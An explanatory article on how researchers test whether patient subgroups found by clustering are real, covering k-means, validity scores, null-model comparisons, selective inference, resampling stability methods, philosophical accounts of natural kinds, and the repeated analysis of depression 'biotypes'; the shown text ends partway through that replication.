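# How experts validate new categories discovered by machine learning

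## Machine-derived categories and what it means to call one real

Machine learning can sort patients who share a diagnosis into smaller groups that no doctor had named. One well-known analysis used the records of thousands of patients with sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection, to sort them into four groups. A hospital then has to decide whether the groups are real and whether to treat the patients in each group differently.

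Most such results come from clustering, which sorts cases into groups by similarity. In the more familiar kind of machine learning, a program learns from examples that people have labelled ("pneumonia", "no pneumonia"), and researchers can count its mistakes by checking its answers against the labels. Clustering has no such labels, and Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* that this makes it hard even to compare two groupings of the same data. Researchers call a proposed group within a diagnosis a subtype, or sometimes a phenotype, subphenotype or biotype.

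*Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* (Miranda, Paul and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that about 30% of medicated patients with depression, and 34% of those with schizophrenia, do not respond even after trying two or more drugs. One explanation is that a single diagnosis covers several illnesses. If so, finding the right groups could help doctors choose which drug to give each patient. *Phenotype clustering in health care* (Loftus and colleagues, 2022) adds that it could help trials enrol the right patients.

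### How an algorithm produces a category

Before any algorithm runs, someone chooses the variables that will represent each patient. This choice limits everything that follows, because clustering produces groups that differ in the chosen variables, such as blood test results or questionnaire answers.

The program then needs a number for how alike two patients are. This is usually the straight-line distance, found by squaring the difference on each variable, adding the squares and taking the square root. The resulting groups can depend heavily on the units. For example, suppose four patients are aged 40, 42, 70 and 72, and their blood creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) is 1, 3, 1 and 3 milligrams per decilitre. The 40-year-old is 2.8 units from the 42-year-old and 30 from the 70-year-old, so the patients pair off by age. Many laboratories report creatinine in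 micromoles per litre instead, which multiplies each value by about 88. The 40-year-old is then 177 units from the 42-year-old and still 30 from the 70-year-old, so the same four patients pair off by kidney function.

Analysts therefore usually rescale each variable so that its standard deviation, a measure of spread, equals 1. For these four patients, the distances are then nearly equal, at 2.0 either way. By rescaling, analysts decide that a typical difference in age should count as much as a typical difference in creatinine.

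The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means, where k is the number of groups the analyst asks for. Boston University's *k-Means Clustering*, a set of course notes, gives the steps:

1. Pick k starting centres, for instance k patients at random.
2. Assign every patient to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the patients assigned to it.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the centres no longer move appreciably.

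This example run sorts six patients into two groups by their rescaled scores for inflammation and kidney damage: A (1, 2), B (2, 1), C (3, 3), D (7, 8), E (8, 6) and F (9, 7). The starting centres are patients A and C.

| Round | Centres | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) and (3, 3) | A, B | C, D, E, F |
| 2 | (1.5, 1.5) and (6.75, 6) | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| 3 | (2, 2) and (8, 7) | A, B, C | D, E, F |

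Patient C starts out with the sicker patients only because C happened to be the nearer starting centre. Once the averages move, C changes sides, and after that nothing changes. The loop is reducing the total squared distance between patients and the centres of their groups,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-c_j\rVert^2,$$

where $C_j$ is a group and $c_j$ its centre. Measured from each group's own average, the total falls from 35.75 for the first grouping to 8 for the last. The procedure can get stuck at a grouping that is not the best one, so analysts normally repeat it from many starting points.

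The final centres are the centroids, the average positions of the clusters' members, and a hospital can use them to place new patients. Someone at (4, 3) is 2.2 from the first centroid and 5.7 from the second, and so joins the first group. Someone at (5, 4) also joins the first group, despite being almost midway between the two centroids, because k-means must place every patient in a group. It would also return two groups from six patients spaced evenly along a line, so careful analysts compare their results with a null model, which is simulated or shuffled data with no groups.

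Hierarchical clustering starts with each patient in a separate group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until one group remains. The output is a tree, and the analyst decides where to cut it. Latent class analysis uses a statistical model instead of distances. It assumes that the population is a mixture of hidden classes, each with its own probabilities. For example, 80% of one class might have a fever, compared with 20% of another. The program searches for the class sizes and probabilities that make the actual records most likely, then gives each patient a probability of belonging to each class. Miranda and colleagues count these probabilities among the advantages of model-based methods, along with a clear measure of how well a given number of classes fits. However, these methods are slower to compute, and the analyst has to choose a suitable model.

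These methods can disagree about the same patients even when they all work correctly, because each uses a different definition of a cluster. Miranda and colleagues call clustering an "ill-defined problem" for this reason. They also recommend that analysts include one group among the numbers of groups they try, since the data may contain no clusters.

Missing data get less attention than the number of groups but can distort the results as much. Doctors tend to order certain blood tests only for patients who look ill. If the analyst drops everyone without the test, the remaining sample is sicker. If the analyst fills the gaps with the average value, the untested patients all land in the middle of the scale, where they may form a "subtype" defined only by their missing data. Chang and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which fills the gaps several times with different plausible values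 so that the analyst can see whether the groups shift. They cite earlier studies in which changes to such preparatory steps strongly affected the results. They also warn against the common habit of choosing settings whose output agrees with what the researchers already believed.

They recommend varying the data preparation, the algorithm and the settings, and trusting the categories that still appear. This is good advice, but if the data themselves contain an artefact, every algorithm may find it.

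### Four things "real" can mean

A researcher who says that the four sepsis groups are real could be claiming any of the following:

1. The patients fall into separate groups, with few people in between.
2. The same groups turn up in other patients, at other hospitals.
3. The members of a group share a cause.
4. Sorting patients by group leads to better decisions.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false, yet people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

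Groups that are clearly separated in one dataset may not appear in another. If researchers pool blood tests from two laboratories that calibrate their machines differently, the patients may fall into two distinct groups. The gap is real, but it comes from the difference in calibration and will vanish in a hospital that uses only one laboratory.

A group can recur without its members sharing a cause. The psychiatrists Kendell and Jablensky (2003) note in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* that many infectious fevers produce the same malaise, sweating, headache and rash, though different organisms cause them. An algorithm working from symptoms could find a "fever with rash" group in every hospital in the world without identifying a disease. Medicine once had similar categories, such as dropsy (swelling from retained fluid) and chlorosis (a form of anaemia),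 which doctors stopped using as diagnoses once they understood the underlying biology.

Conversely, different causes can produce the same appearance. Tuberculosis of the lung and lung cancer may cause almost identical symptoms, so clustering by symptoms could merge two diseases that doctors would want to keep separate. A group can also be recognisable long before anyone knows its cause. Doctors could usually recognise children with Down's syndrome easily, decades before researchers discovered the extra chromosome in 1959.

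A category can be useful without having a natural boundary. Blood pressure varies continuously, and Kendell and Jablensky observe that doctors have to set the threshold for hypertension on pragmatic grounds, but treating people above it still prevents strokes. A shared cause also doesn't guarantee that a category will be useful for treatment. If two genetic variants of a disease respond equally well to the only available drug, telling them apart doesn't change what doctors prescribe.

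Some claims about patient groups found by machine learning need evidence that is harder to collect than others. A team can check whether the groups are separate with the data it already has. It needs new patients to show that the groups recur, and data the algorithm never used, such as genes or tissue samples, to show that the members of a group share a cause. Showing that the groups lead to better decisions usually takes a clinical trial. Miranda and colleagues found 20 studies that used brain imaging to find or interpret psychiatric subtypes, and judged most of them to be proofs of principle that needed larger samples and further validation.

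The people who use a category also ought to understand it. A doctor who acts on a subtype, for example, ought to understand it well enough to notice when a patient doesn't fit. A category could satisfy all four claims and still consist of thirty weighted blood values that nobody can picture. People disagree about how much this matters, since doctors already use some treatments without knowing how they work.

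### Older standards for a valid category

Psychiatrists faced this problem long before machine learning existed, because they have few laboratory tests that can settle a diagnosis. In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, Robins and Guze (1970) proposed five phases for validating a diagnosis: clinical description, laboratory study, exclusion of other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and study of their families. When they applied the scheme to schizophrenia, follow-up and family studies separated patients with a poor outlook from those with a good one, and they concluded that the good-outlook form was a different illness rather than mild schizophrenia. *The Validity of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, France and colleagues, 2005) reports that later authors added response to treatment and the stability of the diagnosis over time. Much of this evidence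 comes from outside the symptoms that define the diagnosis. Evidence that played no part in creating a category is called an external validator.

Kendell and Jablensky identified a flaw in Robins and Guze's scheme. Robins and Guze took a raised rate of the disorder among patients' relatives as a strong sign of "a valid entity", but relatives will also show a raised rate if the illness varies continuously from mild to severe. When predictions of outcome were imperfect, Robins and Guze inferred that the diagnostic criteria needed refining and did not consider that there might be no boundary to find. The same objection applies directly to clustering. If an algorithm divides a continuum of severity into four clusters, the clusters will differ in their death rates, and they will very probably differ again in the next hospital.

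Kendell and Jablensky proposed a stricter rule. A diagnosis based on symptoms is valid only if a "zone of rarity", a region with few patients, separates it from neighbouring disorders and from normality. A diagnosis based on something deeper, such as a gene or a tissue abnormality, needs a clear qualitative difference at that level. They treated validity as all or nothing, but usefulness as a matter of degree that depends on the purpose. For example, the definition of schizophrenia in DSM-IV, the 1994 edition of the American diagnostic manual, predicts outcome well, largely because it requires the illness to have lasted some time, but a broader definition works better for studying heredity.

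Psychologists had faced the same difficulty in measurement. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how anyone could validate a test of something like anxiety, for which no perfect measure exists. They answered that a construct, their word for a postulated attribute of people, gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. In their example, a test correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of a student's tenseness, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class or career aims. The positive results fit anxiety, and the null results make it fairly safe to reject the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition.

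Any single link in such a network is weak, because when two measures fail to agree, the fault could lie in either of them or in the construct. Cronbach and Meehl accept this and conclude that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". But they also hold that nobody can maintain a claim against repeated negative results.

Cronbach and Meehl's account of the thermometer bears most directly on machine-made categories. People first trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. It then proved more consistent than touch and made other regularities clearer, such as samples of one material melting at nearly the same reading. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why it worked, and by then people trusted it more than touch. Similarly, researchers may at first rely on doctors' judgement to support a new category and later use the category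 to correct that judgement. Agreement with existing diagnoses is a sensible first check on a set of clusters, but it can't be the final one, because a clustering that agreed perfectly would have discovered nothing. Cronbach and Meehl add that someone who rejects the theory behind a test cannot accept its validation, which is one reason users need to know what a category is supposed to mean.

### Natural kinds and practical kinds

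Philosophers discuss the same question under the name of natural kinds. Things can be sorted in countless ways, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes the common assumption that some of these ways are privileged. Chemical elements and biological species are standard examples. In the strictest version, each kind has an essence that all its members and nothing else have, such as atomic number 79 for gold.

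Few diseases are so tidy. The philosopher Richard Boyd offered a looser account, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Individual members may lack some of these properties. An albino tiger is still a tiger, for example, because common descent and interbreeding hold the typical traits together. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, say that Boyd's theory is becoming the received view among philosophers of science, but object that it neglects many kinds. Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2010), in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, apply a version of it to mental illness. They describe disorders as fuzzy sets with central and marginal members, held together by networks of mutually reinforcing causes.

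They disagree with Kendell and Jablensky on this point. If a disorder can have fuzzy edges and still be a kind, then the existence of many in-between patients is not by itself evidence against a subtype. The subtype needs a mechanism, and a clustering algorithm gives at most a hint of where to look for one.

Another answer is that categories are practical kinds, which people define for a purpose. In *The Practical Kinds Model as a Pragmatist Theory of Classification*, Zachar (2002) argues that internal structure alone doesn't settle what belongs in a category, though he doesn't deny that things have such structure. He suggests that even the category of gold could be revised. He imagines Earth joining a galactic community in which ordinary gold is too common to serve as currency and a particular isotope matters instead. People would then have a reason to define the category differently, even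 though the atoms had not changed.

The two views are more compatible than they first appear, and Zachar is an author of both papers. Kendler and colleagues grant that practical kinds suit a manual meant to be useful, but prefer mechanisms when the aim of psychiatry is to explain. Tsou (2016), in *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and the history of the DSM*, argues that the manual itself should classify natural kinds, because those are the categories that support prediction. His argument has merit when conditions change, because a cut-off that works with today's tests and drugs may stop working with new ones, and without a mechanism it is difficult to predict when.

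Many accepted medical diagnoses are doubtful by any of the stricter standards. Kendell and Jablensky conclude that most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, have not been shown to be valid in their sense, though many remain invaluable to clinicians. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (Phillips et al., 2012) reports a similar view from Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV. He holds that the categories are constructs that do not match real disease entities, although the illness and the suffering are real. The problem extends beyond psychiatry. Diabetes and irritable bowel syndrome, like hypertension, shade into normality without a visible gap.

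Kendell and Jablensky stress that nobody had done the necessary research for most psychiatric diagnoses, so the failure to show a boundary doesn't mean that there is none. Even so, a hospital that rejected every category with blurred edges would have to stop diagnosing high blood pressure. It can reasonably hold a new subtype to a higher standard in other respects, because decades of treatment trials support the cut-off for hypertension, while a newly published cluster usually has no such trials behind it.

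## Testing whether the data contain separate groups

K-means returns groups even from data that have none, and an ordinary statistical test will then usually declare those groups different. Suppose a hospital measures one inflammation marker in 200 patients, and the values follow a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. There is only one group here, and most patients are near the middle of it. K-means with k = 2 cuts the curve at about its mean. The upper half then averages about 0.80 and the lower half about −0.80, and the standard deviation within each half shrinks to about 0.60. With 100 patients in each half, the t statistic, the usual measure for comparing two averages, is

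$$t=\frac{0.80-(-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}}}\approx 19.$$

Researchers normally call a difference significant when t exceeds about 2, so a t of 19 misleadingly looks like overwhelming evidence for two kinds of patient. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, raising t to nearly 60 with 1,000 patients in each half.

The threshold of 2 is valid only if the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the measurements. If a coin toss had divided the 200 patients, t would fall between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. K-means instead put the high values in one group and the low values in the other, so the test was certain to find a large difference. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls this "double dipping", because the analyst uses the same data to form the groups and then to test them. Papers that propose subtypes often include a table showing that the groups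 differ significantly on their blood tests. For variables used in the clustering, the table is a useful description of the groups, but its p-values are not evidence that the groups exist.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed that the test still fails when researchers split the patients at random, cluster the first half, sort the second half into the resulting groups, and test for a difference only in the second half. In the bell curve example, the first set of patients yields the rule "above 0 or below 0". Applying that rule to 200 new patients again separates the high values from the low ones, so t is again about 19.

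### Scores for the number of groups

Analysts usually compute a score for two groups, three groups and so on, then choose the number with the best score. Two of the most common scores are the silhouette and the Calinski-Harabasz index.

For each patient $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance to the other members of the same group, and $b(i)$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The patient's silhouette is

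$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}.$$

The silhouette score is close to 1 for a patient deep inside a distinct group, about 0 for one on a border, and negative for one who is closer to another group than to their own. In the earlier example with six patients, patient C's average distance is 2.2 to the others in the first group and 6.5 to the patients in the second, which gives a score of 0.66. The average score for all six patients is 0.75.

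The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them:

$$CH(k)=\frac{B_k/(k-1)}{W_k/(n-k)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, and $W_k$ is the sum of the squared distances from each patient to their group's centroid, which k-means reduces. $B_k$ is the sum, over all groups, of the group's size times the squared distance from its centroid to the overall average. For the six patients, $B_2$ is 91.5 and $W_2$ is 8, so the index is 45.75.

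Neither score is defined for a single group, because the silhouette needs a second group to compute $b(i)$ and the Calinski-Harabasz formula would divide by zero. The analyst can therefore use them to compare the divisions tried, but not to compare any division with leaving the data undivided. The scores can also be high when the data contain no separate groups. The single bell curve, cut at its mean, has an average silhouette of about 0.55. With one variable and two groups, the Calinski-Harabasz index is the square of the t statistic, so the 200 patients score about 350, far more than the six patients who do form two clumps.

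Both scores also work best for groups of certain shapes. Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* that the silhouette suits compact, well-separated, roughly round groups, and that the Calinski-Harabasz index was built for round groups with little internal variance. Biological data often have long tails and overlapping groups, so the number of groups with the best score may be wrong even when groups exist.

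### Comparison with data that have no groups

A score of 0.55 means little until the analyst knows what the same method would give on data without groups. A comparison with a null model supplies this:

1. Choose a way to generate data with no groups, for example by drawing patients from one bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real data.
2. Generate many such datasets, say 999, each as large as the real one.
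3. Run the whole analysis on each, including any selection of variables and the search for the best number of groups.
4. Count the null datasets that score at least as well as the real one. If 29 of them do, the p-value is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.03.

Analysts can easily do step 3 incompletely. If they try seven different numbers of groups on the real data but only one on the null data, the real data have more chances to score well. Researchers re-examined a well-known set of depression subtypes by comparing results from real and null data.

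The choice of null model matters as much as the procedure. One quick method shuffles each variable separately among the patients, which breaks up any groups but also destroys the correlations between variables. Patients plotted on two correlated markers form a long, thin cloud, and splitting it across the middle gives better scores than splitting a round one. Real data can therefore score better than shuffled data just because the markers are correlated.

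The gap statistic, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2001, builds the comparison into the choice of k. The within-group total $W_k$ shrinks as k grows, even in data without groups, so the method measures whether it shrinks faster than it would in reference data. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, give the formula as

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\log W_k]-\log W_k,$$

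where the first term is the average over reference datasets. The analyst takes the smallest k for which $\mathrm{Gap}(k)\ge \mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ allows for random variation between the reference datasets. Unlike the silhouette, the gap statistic has a value at k = 1.

A common reference is data spread evenly over the same range. Cutting an even spread in half leaves a quarter of the original squared distance, so $\log W$ falls by 1.39. Cutting a bell curve in half leaves 36%, so $\log W$ falls by only 1.01. The gap is therefore 0.37 lower at two groups than at one, and the method correctly chooses one group. If the data instead form two bell curves of equal size with centres six standard deviations apart, cutting between them leaves about 10%. $\log W$ then falls by 2.30, and the gap is 0.92 higher at two groups than at one.

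The choice of reference data can also cause errors. Suppose two markers have a correlation of 0.9 and the patients form a single bell-shaped cloud. Cutting the cloud across its long axis lowers $\log W$ by 0.93, but cutting the evenly filled reference square lowers it by only 0.47, so the gap statistic indicates two groups instead of one. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a second version that aligns the reference box with the long axis of the data, which fixes this case.

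The gap statistic can underestimate or overestimate the number of groups. When Wu and colleagues simulated three groups of 10 points each, it often indicated only one, even when the three were far apart. Wycik and colleagues cite earlier work in which it greatly overestimated the number of groups in gene-activity data from tumours.

SigClust, which Liu and colleagues published in 2008 for data with many more variables than patients, tests whether a single bell-shaped distribution could explain the data. It splits the patients into two groups with k-means and computes the share of the total squared distance that remains within the groups, which is $W_2/W_1$ in the notation above. It then simulates many datasets from one bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in each direction as the real data, and splits each in two. The p-value is the proportion of simulated datasets whose share is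 at least as small as the real one.

A small p-value is evidence against one bell-shaped distribution, and people easily read it as evidence for separate groups. The share that remains can be worked out for a few simple cases with one variable:

| Shape of the data | Separate groups | Share remaining after a cut in two |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | No | 0.36 |
| Even spread from low to high | No | 0.25 |
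| Two bell curves, centres 2 standard deviations apart | Yes, overlapping | 0.32 |
| Two bell curves, centres 6 standard deviations apart | Yes, distinct | 0.10 |

With enough patients, SigClust would reject a single bell curve for the evenly spread data, even though the data have no gap. By its measure, the evenly spread data look more clustered than the two overlapping groups. Long tails and lopsided distributions, both common in blood tests, can also lead to rejection.

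When two bell curves of equal size and width have centres only two standard deviations apart, their sum has a single peak with no dip in the middle. Kendell and Jablensky's "zone of rarity" would then be missing even though the patients came from two distinct populations. A team claiming a zone of rarity has to show the dip itself, but a team that finds no dip can't conclude that there is only one population.

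### Correcting the test for the clustering

Gao and colleagues instead corrected the test for a difference between groups. Their method is a form of selective inference, a set of statistical methods for testing a hypothesis that the same data suggested. Like an ordinary test, it calculates how often the distance between two groups' averages would be at least as large as the one observed if their true averages were the same. But it counts only the datasets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two groups, rather than all the datasets that could arise.

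To find those datasets, they move the two groups towards each other and apart along the line that joins their centres, leaving all other cases where they are. At each distance they work out whether the algorithm would still return the same groups. In one of their examples the observed distance $D$ is 4, and the algorithm returns the same groups whenever it is at least 2.8. The corrected p-value is

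$$P(D\ge 4\mid D\ge 2.8)=\frac{P(D\ge 4)}{P(D\ge 2.8)},$$

computed on the assumption that the true averages are equal. The ordinary test uses only the top of the fraction. It treats a distance of 4 as a surprise, when the algorithm would never have proposed these groups at a distance below 2.8.

The corrected test was tried on white blood cells whose types were already known. Hierarchical clustering first divided 600 memory T cells, all of one type as far as anyone knows, into three groups based on the activity of 500 genes. The ordinary test gave p-values below $10^{-307}$ for every pair of groups. The corrected test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70, which is little evidence that the groups were distinct. Clustering was then applied to a mix of 200 memory T cells, 200 B cells and 200 monocytes. The clusters matched the three types almost exactly, and the corrected p-values were $10^{-27}$ or less,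 which is strong evidence that these groups were distinct.

The corrected test can miss real differences, though. On measurements of 107 penguins, it correctly found no difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary test). But it also gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters from different species, even though the pairs looked well separated on a plot. This happens when the observed distance is barely above the smallest distance at which the algorithm would return the same groups, because the fraction is then close to 1.

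The method assumes that variation in the data follows a bell curve of known width. In practice, analysts have to estimate that width, and Gao and colleagues recommend choosing a high estimate over a low one. A high estimate protects against false positives but makes real differences harder to detect.

A limitation that matters more for disease subtypes is that the test only checks whether two groups have the same average true value, where each patient's measurement is modeled as a true value plus random noise. If severity varies smoothly from mild to severe and the measurements are accurate, the milder half and the sicker half have different true averages, so the test will correctly report a difference even though no boundary separates them.

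*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) adapts the approach to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) adapts it to test one variable at a time. A doctor needs this kind of test before saying that a subtype has, for example, higher creatinine.

Wu and colleagues used corrected p-values to choose the number of groups. Their version of hierarchical clustering picks each merge at random, with closer pairs more likely, instead of always merging the closest pair. Because they know the exact probabilities, they can compute the correction without long simulations. The procedure tests merges between reasonably large groups and stops at the first one that would join groups with significantly different averages. On 2,000 simulated datasets with no groups, it reported more than one group 60.8% of the time with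 ordinary p-values and less than 1% of the time with corrected ones. The procedure offers a guarantee only against finding too many groups, so it can still find too few. In the penguin data, it found two groups, although there were three species.

### Why stable groups can still be unreal

Another way to check a clustering is to change the data slightly and see whether the groups survive. In consensus clustering, the analyst repeatedly draws a random sample of the patients, perhaps 80% of them, and clusters each sample. For every pair of patients $i$ and $j$, the consensus value is

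$$M_{ij}=\frac{\text{times } i \text{ and } j \text{ fell in the same group}}{\text{times the sample contained both}}.$$

If 64 of 100 samples contain both patients and the patients share a group in 60 of those, the value is 60/64, or 0.94. When groups are stable, nearly all values are close to 0 or 1, and a heat map of the matrix shows solid blocks along the diagonal.

A single bell curve can also produce convincing blocks like these. Each sample has nearly the same mean, so k-means cuts the curve in nearly the same place. Moving the cut by a tenth of a standard deviation changes the group of only about 4% of patients. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings is then about 0.85, where 1 means they are identical and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 2014, Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues found that consensus clustering could divide simulated data with a single peak into apparently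 stable clusters. They recommended comparing the result with null data that keep the correlations between genes. They also proposed counting the pairs with intermediate consensus values instead of judging the heat map by eye.

Instability is more informative than stability. Groups that change whenever a few patients are removed from the data should not be the basis for a treatment. Stable groups may be real, but the algorithm may also be dividing a continuum at the same point each time.

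Two methods from 2026 make these checks more systematic. *ERICA* (Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani, 2026) clusters a random 80% of the cases, assigns the remaining 20% to the resulting groups, and repeats this 200 times, matching groups between rounds by their centroids. It then places each case in the group it was assigned to most often and scores it by the proportion of its assignments that went there. A patient left out in 40 rounds and assigned to the same group in 36 of them scores 0.9. The ERICA statistic averages the scores within each group and then across groups. Random assignment to $K$ groups would give $1/K$.

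On simulated data with four true groups and 10,000 cases, k-means and Ward's hierarchical clustering found four groups in all nine versions, with a statistic of at least 0.94. In a harder test with 100 cases and 1,000 noisy variables, k-means incorrectly found two groups, with a nearly perfect statistic of 0.992.

Sorooshyari and colleagues then turned to three sets of breast cancer samples, a disease in which influential studies had used clustering to establish four molecular subtypes. Using 22,283 gene measurements per tumour, they obtained these numbers of groups, with the ERICA statistic in brackets:

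| Dataset | k-means | Hierarchical (Ward) | Hierarchical (single linkage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz | 2 (0.75) | 6 (0.64) | 2 (0.91) |
| Transbig | 2 (0.88) | 7 (0.60) | 7 (0.68) |
| VDX | 5 (0.54) | 2 (0.87) | 6 (0.69) |

None of the nine analyses selected four groups. When the team set k-means to find four in the VDX data, even the most stable group scored only 0.49. The team suggests that the data support two tumour types on a cautious reading and six or seven on a more exploratory one. These results seriously weaken any case for the four subtypes that relies on clustering alone. They are weaker evidence against the subtypes' existence, because most of those 22,283 measurements may have little to do with tumour type and could obscure the ones that do. The groupings were generally more stable when the team used only three selected genes.

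The baseline of $1/K$ is also easy to exceed. It assumes that cases are assigned to groups at random, but k-means cuts a continuum in a consistent place. In a large sample from a single bell curve, nearly every case would fall on the same side of the cut each time, so the statistic for two groups would be close to 1 instead of 0.5.

CARVE, the software by Wycik and colleagues, adds a check on prediction. To measure stability, it clusters two overlapping samples and uses the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the two clusterings agree on the cases they share. To measure what the team calls generalizability, it clusters one sample and trains a classifier to predict the group labels. The classifier then labels the remaining cases, and CARVE compares those labels with a separate clustering of the same cases. By default, the software selects the largest number of groups whose stability is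 within one standard error of the best.

Wycik and colleagues tested CARVE on six kinds of simulated data with five true groups. CARVE did best when the groups had complicated shapes or were hidden by irrelevant variables. In the hardest version with 1,536 irrelevant variables, its groups matched the true ones with an adjusted Rand index of 0.88, against 0.68 for the silhouette. On simple round groups at the hardest setting, the silhouette did slightly better than CARVE (0.79 against 0.77), and on one set of long-tailed data the gap statistic did clearly better (0.81 against 0.70).

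CARVE's lead on data with irrelevant variables probably doesn't come only from choosing the right number of groups, since it picked exactly five in just a quarter of those runs. The lead may also come partly from how CARVE built its final groups, by combining many clusterings, while the older scores had to use a single one.

In one example with real data, CARVE's prediction check found four groups among 1,358 mouse stem cells, matching the four days on which the original researchers had collected them. Three older scoring methods gave two groups. The match shows that CARVE can recover known structure. But the cells were changing gradually throughout the week, so some of the separation probably comes from the collection schedule. Sampling every few hours might have filled in the gaps between groups.

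A classifier can't show that the groups are separate either. If clustering had split a single bell curve at 0, the classifier would learn the rule "above 0 or below 0" and predict the groups of new patients almost perfectly.

Chang and colleagues include both kinds of check in a longer workflow. They advise researchers to set aside test data before any cleaning or exploration, and to write down the validation plan before the analysis starts. In their worked example, astronomers want to use chemical make-up to group 3,286 stars in dense clusters around the Milky Way by shared origin. Earlier studies had disagreed about the number of groups, and several had concluded that nobody could cluster these data with confidence. Chang and colleagues held back 658 stars and planned to vary the quality filters, the set of chemical elements, the treatment of missing values and the clustering method.

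The star analysis considers 2 to 30 groups, ERICA's search begins at two, and CARVE's simulations compared three to seven, so none of them could have found that the data form a single group. A team using such methods on patients can check for this possibility by running the same resampling on null data, which have realistic correlations but no separate groups. If the groups found in the real data are no more stable than those found in the null data, their stability is not evidence that the patients fall into separate groups.

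## The depression biotypes and the attempts to reproduce them

In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues reported using brain scans to divide depression into four "biotypes". Patients with one biotype improved far more often than the rest when treated with magnetic brain stimulation. The diagnosis of depression leaves room for subtypes because it requires five of nine symptoms, so two patients can qualify with only one symptom in common.

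In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) repeated the study's analysis on other patients and added the tests that the original team had left out.

### From brain scans to four biotypes

The biotypes came from 220 patients whose depression had persisted through at least two drug treatments. Each patient lay in a scanner with no task while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The team divided the brain into 258 regions and calculated how closely activity in each pair rose and fell together, which gave more than 33,000 correlations per patient. Researchers call these correlations "connections", although they don't show that two regions are physically connected.

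Clustering all of these numbers could easily produce groups that differ in something irrelevant, such as brain size. The team therefore looked for connections related to symptoms, which clinicians had rated on the 17 items of the Hamilton scale for depression. The analysis had four steps:

1. Correlate every connection with every symptom across the patients, and keep the 178 or so connections with the strongest correlations.
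2. Use canonical correlation analysis to reduce those connections to two scores per patient.
3. Apply hierarchical clustering to the two scores.
4. Choose four groups, partly because the Calinski-Harabasz index was highest there.

Canonical correlation analysis starts with two sets of measurements on the same people. It looks for a weighted sum of each set such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. If $x$ holds a patient's connections and $y$ holds the same patient's symptoms, the method finds the weights $a$ and $b$ that achieve

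$$\rho=\max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(a^\top x,\; b^\top y).$$

For instance, the brain score might be 0.5 times one connection minus 0.3 times another, and so on through all 178, while the symptom score might be 0.8 times insomnia plus 0.6 times anxiety. The canonical correlation, $\rho$, is the highest correlation any such pair of scores can reach. The method then finds a second pair, the most highly correlated one whose scores are uncorrelated with those in the first.

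In the 2017 study, one brain score correlated with loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and the other with anxiety and insomnia, both at above 0.9. According to Mihalik, Adams and Huys (2020), in *Canonical correlation analysis for identifying biotypes of depression*, the biotypes amounted to the four combinations of high and low scores. That should have raised some suspicion, because an algorithm told to find four groups in a single round cloud of patients would probably divide it into similar quarters.

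To check their results, Drysdale and colleagues assigned another 92 patients to the biotypes using only their scans. The symptoms in each biotype resembled those in the discovery group. The researchers also examined 124 patients who had received five weeks of magnetic stimulation. In biotype 1, 33 of 40 patients improved by more than a quarter on the Hamilton scale, compared with 25 of 41 in biotype 3, 8 of 27 in biotype 4 and 4 of 16 in biotype 2.

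### The analysis repeated on other patients

Dinga and colleagues had scans of 187 people with depression, an anxiety disorder or both, from two Dutch studies. Of 37,675 connections, they kept the 150 that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms, which gave the same ratio of connections to patients as in the original study. The canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97. Both had p-values below 0.0001 on the conventional significance test, which the original team had also used.

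The team then shuffled the symptom ratings 1,999 times, so that each brain scan was paired with another person's symptoms, and each time repeated both the selection of connections and the canonical correlation analysis. The first correlation was at least as high as the real one in 64% of the shuffles, and the second in 99% (p = 0.64 and 0.99), so neither real correlation was stronger than expected by chance.

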